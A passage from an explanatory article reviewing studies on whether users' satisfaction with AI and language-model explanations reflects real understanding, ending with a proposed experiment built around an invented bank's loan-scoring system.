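Participants practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's decision after each one, then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Their predictions were less accurate when the highlighting was 70 or 55 per cent correct than when it was fully correct. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance.

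Participants' ratings of how well informed they felt correlated with the accuracy of their predictions only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. If this holds more widely, a bank could treat satisfaction scores as some evidence of customers' understanding only after checking that its letters were accurate, and it could not use the scores to make that check. Baer and colleagues made this comparison after the main analysis, so it needs repeating.

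Some participants also predicted the decisions correctly but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Prediction tests can miss errors too, so it is worth also asking people to describe the system in their own words.

### Satisfying answers from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when no one asks. To test the effect of such reasons, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model, Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

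These are the results for answers without sources:

| | Theta right, no explanation | Theta right, explanation | Theta wrong, no explanation | Theta wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' answers that were correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Participants who were satisfied and had no further question | 29% | 72% | 35% | 72% |

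An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, though the harm was small, at less than five percentage points. People rated the justifications of wrong answers almost as highly as those of right ones, and were about as likely to be satisfied with either. Participants counted as satisfied if they selected a statement saying they were satisfied with the response instead of writing a follow-up question. Someone might have selected the statement just to finish quickly, though this would apply equally to right and wrong answers.

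The questions were deliberately hard, and fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Participants' satisfaction better distinguished right answers from wrong ones when they could check the answers. With links to sources but no explanation, 66 per cent were satisfied with right answers and 53 per cent with wrong ones. The links also reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent, although participants opened them only about a quarter of the time.

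Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One such explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. If a more fluent model had made the same mistake without contradicting itself, readers would not have had this warning.

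### Arguments for and against an answer

If a one-sided explanation makes people too willing to agree, a system could also give them the case against its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with high school graduates, who judged whether a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Few participants could solve the problems unaided. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned money for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

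One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated while working towards the answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated as helpful |
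|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

People rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the best rating to the one-sided argument, which another model had written after the AI had answered, and the worst to the text the AI had produced while working out its answer. The one-sided argument also led them to accept more wrong answers than any other explanation did.

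People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this version helped participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But in their own figures, the summary also helped a little on both counts, and the full trace led to the same overall accuracy as the two-sided version, about 60 per cent. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54 and 47 per cent is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

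Whether participants judged answers better when they felt helped also depended on the type of explanation. They judged the answer correctly 64 per cent of the time when they rated a two-sided explanation as helpful, compared with 51 per cent when they rated it as unhelpful. With reasoning traces, the figures were 56 per cent for helpful and 67 per cent for unhelpful. Participants who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, probably because they took the AI's apparent effort as proof that it was right.

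The bank could also write a two-sided letter, giving its reasons and then mentioning what would make the refusal a mistake, such as a debt the applicant had already repaid. Applicants might find that less satisfying than a confident letter, but they would know what to check.

### Reasons to keep measuring satisfaction

Buçinca and colleagues accept that ratings of preference and trust may predict whether people will attend to an AI's explanations in real settings, which matters because people can't learn from explanations they don't read. They recommend using these ratings alongside measures of performance.

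Some ratings in the Social Security experiment did correlate with performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors in the test (r = −.39). This satisfaction accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in errors, a modest share. People who thought the explanations had given them more insight also made smaller errors (r = −.32). Satisfaction with the agent did not correlate significantly with errors.

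However, participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test, before they filled in the survey. Someone who had just earned most of the bonus had good reason to agree that the practice had prepared them well. The correlations may therefore reflect the effect of success on satisfaction rather than a link between satisfaction and understanding.

Pal, Bau and Singh found more favourable evidence in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026). They took the reasoning one language model had produced for a medical calculation, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the rest to other models. If the other models reached the same answer, the reasoning had evidently communicated something. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated samples of the reasoning for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had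 understood it. They gave higher ratings to the kinds of reasoning that led models to more consistent answers.

This suggests that people can recognise a clear explanation, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a correct one, because the models also counted as consistent when they all reached the same wrong answer. The ratings were more closely related to consistency than to accuracy. A letter blaming the refusal entirely on debt would probably do well on such a test, since every reader would draw the same mistaken conclusion. The study also compared only four ways of producing the reasoning, and none of the raters was a lay user.

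In their 2018 report, Hoffman and colleagues propose measuring satisfaction together with users' mental models, curiosity, trust and performance with the system. Criticism of satisfaction ratings therefore applies mostly to researchers who use the questionnaire without the other measures.

### A study for lay users

An experiment with the invented bank could include all the measures that the earlier studies used separately. Researchers would randomly assign people without training in AI to three groups, which would go through the same five stages:

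1. **Reading.** Everyone sees eight past applications, some approved and some refused, with the applicants' details and the bank's decisions. One group sees nothing else. The second also sees a placebic letter for each application, and the third an informative letter of the same length.
2. **Questionnaire.** Participants fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale before they take any test, so that their scores can't influence their ratings. The group without letters rates only how well it understands the system.
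3. **Prediction.** Participants predict the decisions on 12 new applications, half of which the bank would approve. They receive no letters and no feedback, and afterwards describe in their own words how the bank decides.
4. **Decisions.** Participants choose the best next step for 15 refused applicants, with recommendations from an AI adviser that is wrong in five cases. They earn a bonus for each correct choice.
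5. **Results.** Participants see how they did and rate their understanding again.

For the applicant with a score of 7, the informative letter could be the earlier sentence, "Your debt was too high for someone with your income and time in the job." A placebic letter would be "Your application did not reach the level that our system requires to approve a loan." Both have 15 words, so length can't affect the ratings.

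The prediction test should include cases where a simple but mistaken idea of the system gives the wrong answer:

| Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision | Mistaken idea that the case detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 14 − 9 + 1 = 6 | Refused | A high income is always enough |
| 30,000 | 0 | 1 | 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 | Refused | Only debt counts |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 6 − 1.5 + 4 = 8.5 | Approved | A low income always leads to refusal |

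In the decision task, the applicant with a score of 7 might be able to either take a new job that pays 50,000 or stay in the old one and pay off 5,000 of debt. The new job would reset their time in the job to zero, so the score would be 10 − 3 + 0 = 7 and they would be refused again. Paying off the debt would raise the score to 8.5. If the adviser wrongly recommended the new job, the group without explanations would see only the recommendation, and the placebic group would also read that this step offers the best chance of approval. The informative group would read that a higher income raises the score. That is true, but someone who has understood that time in the job also counts should notice that the explanation leaves this out.

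The adviser could also give wrong advice about complaints, such as telling the applicant that there are no grounds for contesting the refusal when the bank has counted a debt of 5,000 twice. This would test whether a satisfying explanation discourages people from challenging a mistake.

The researchers should report decisions separately for right and wrong advice, because an average would not show whether an explanation helps people judge the advice or only makes them more likely to follow it. They should also decide in advance which participants to exclude and what difference in satisfaction would be too small to matter. On the five-point scale, a quarter of a point might be a sensible margin. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the study would need about 175 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if people like both letters equally.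 That is nearly three times as many per group as in the Social Security experiment.

Finally, the researchers should check whether the more satisfied participants in each group also predict better. Suppose they do among readers of the informative letter, but readers of the placebic letter are just as satisfied and predict no better than people who had no letter. The bank could then use its questionnaire to find applicants whom the informative letter had failed to help, but not to choose between the two letters.
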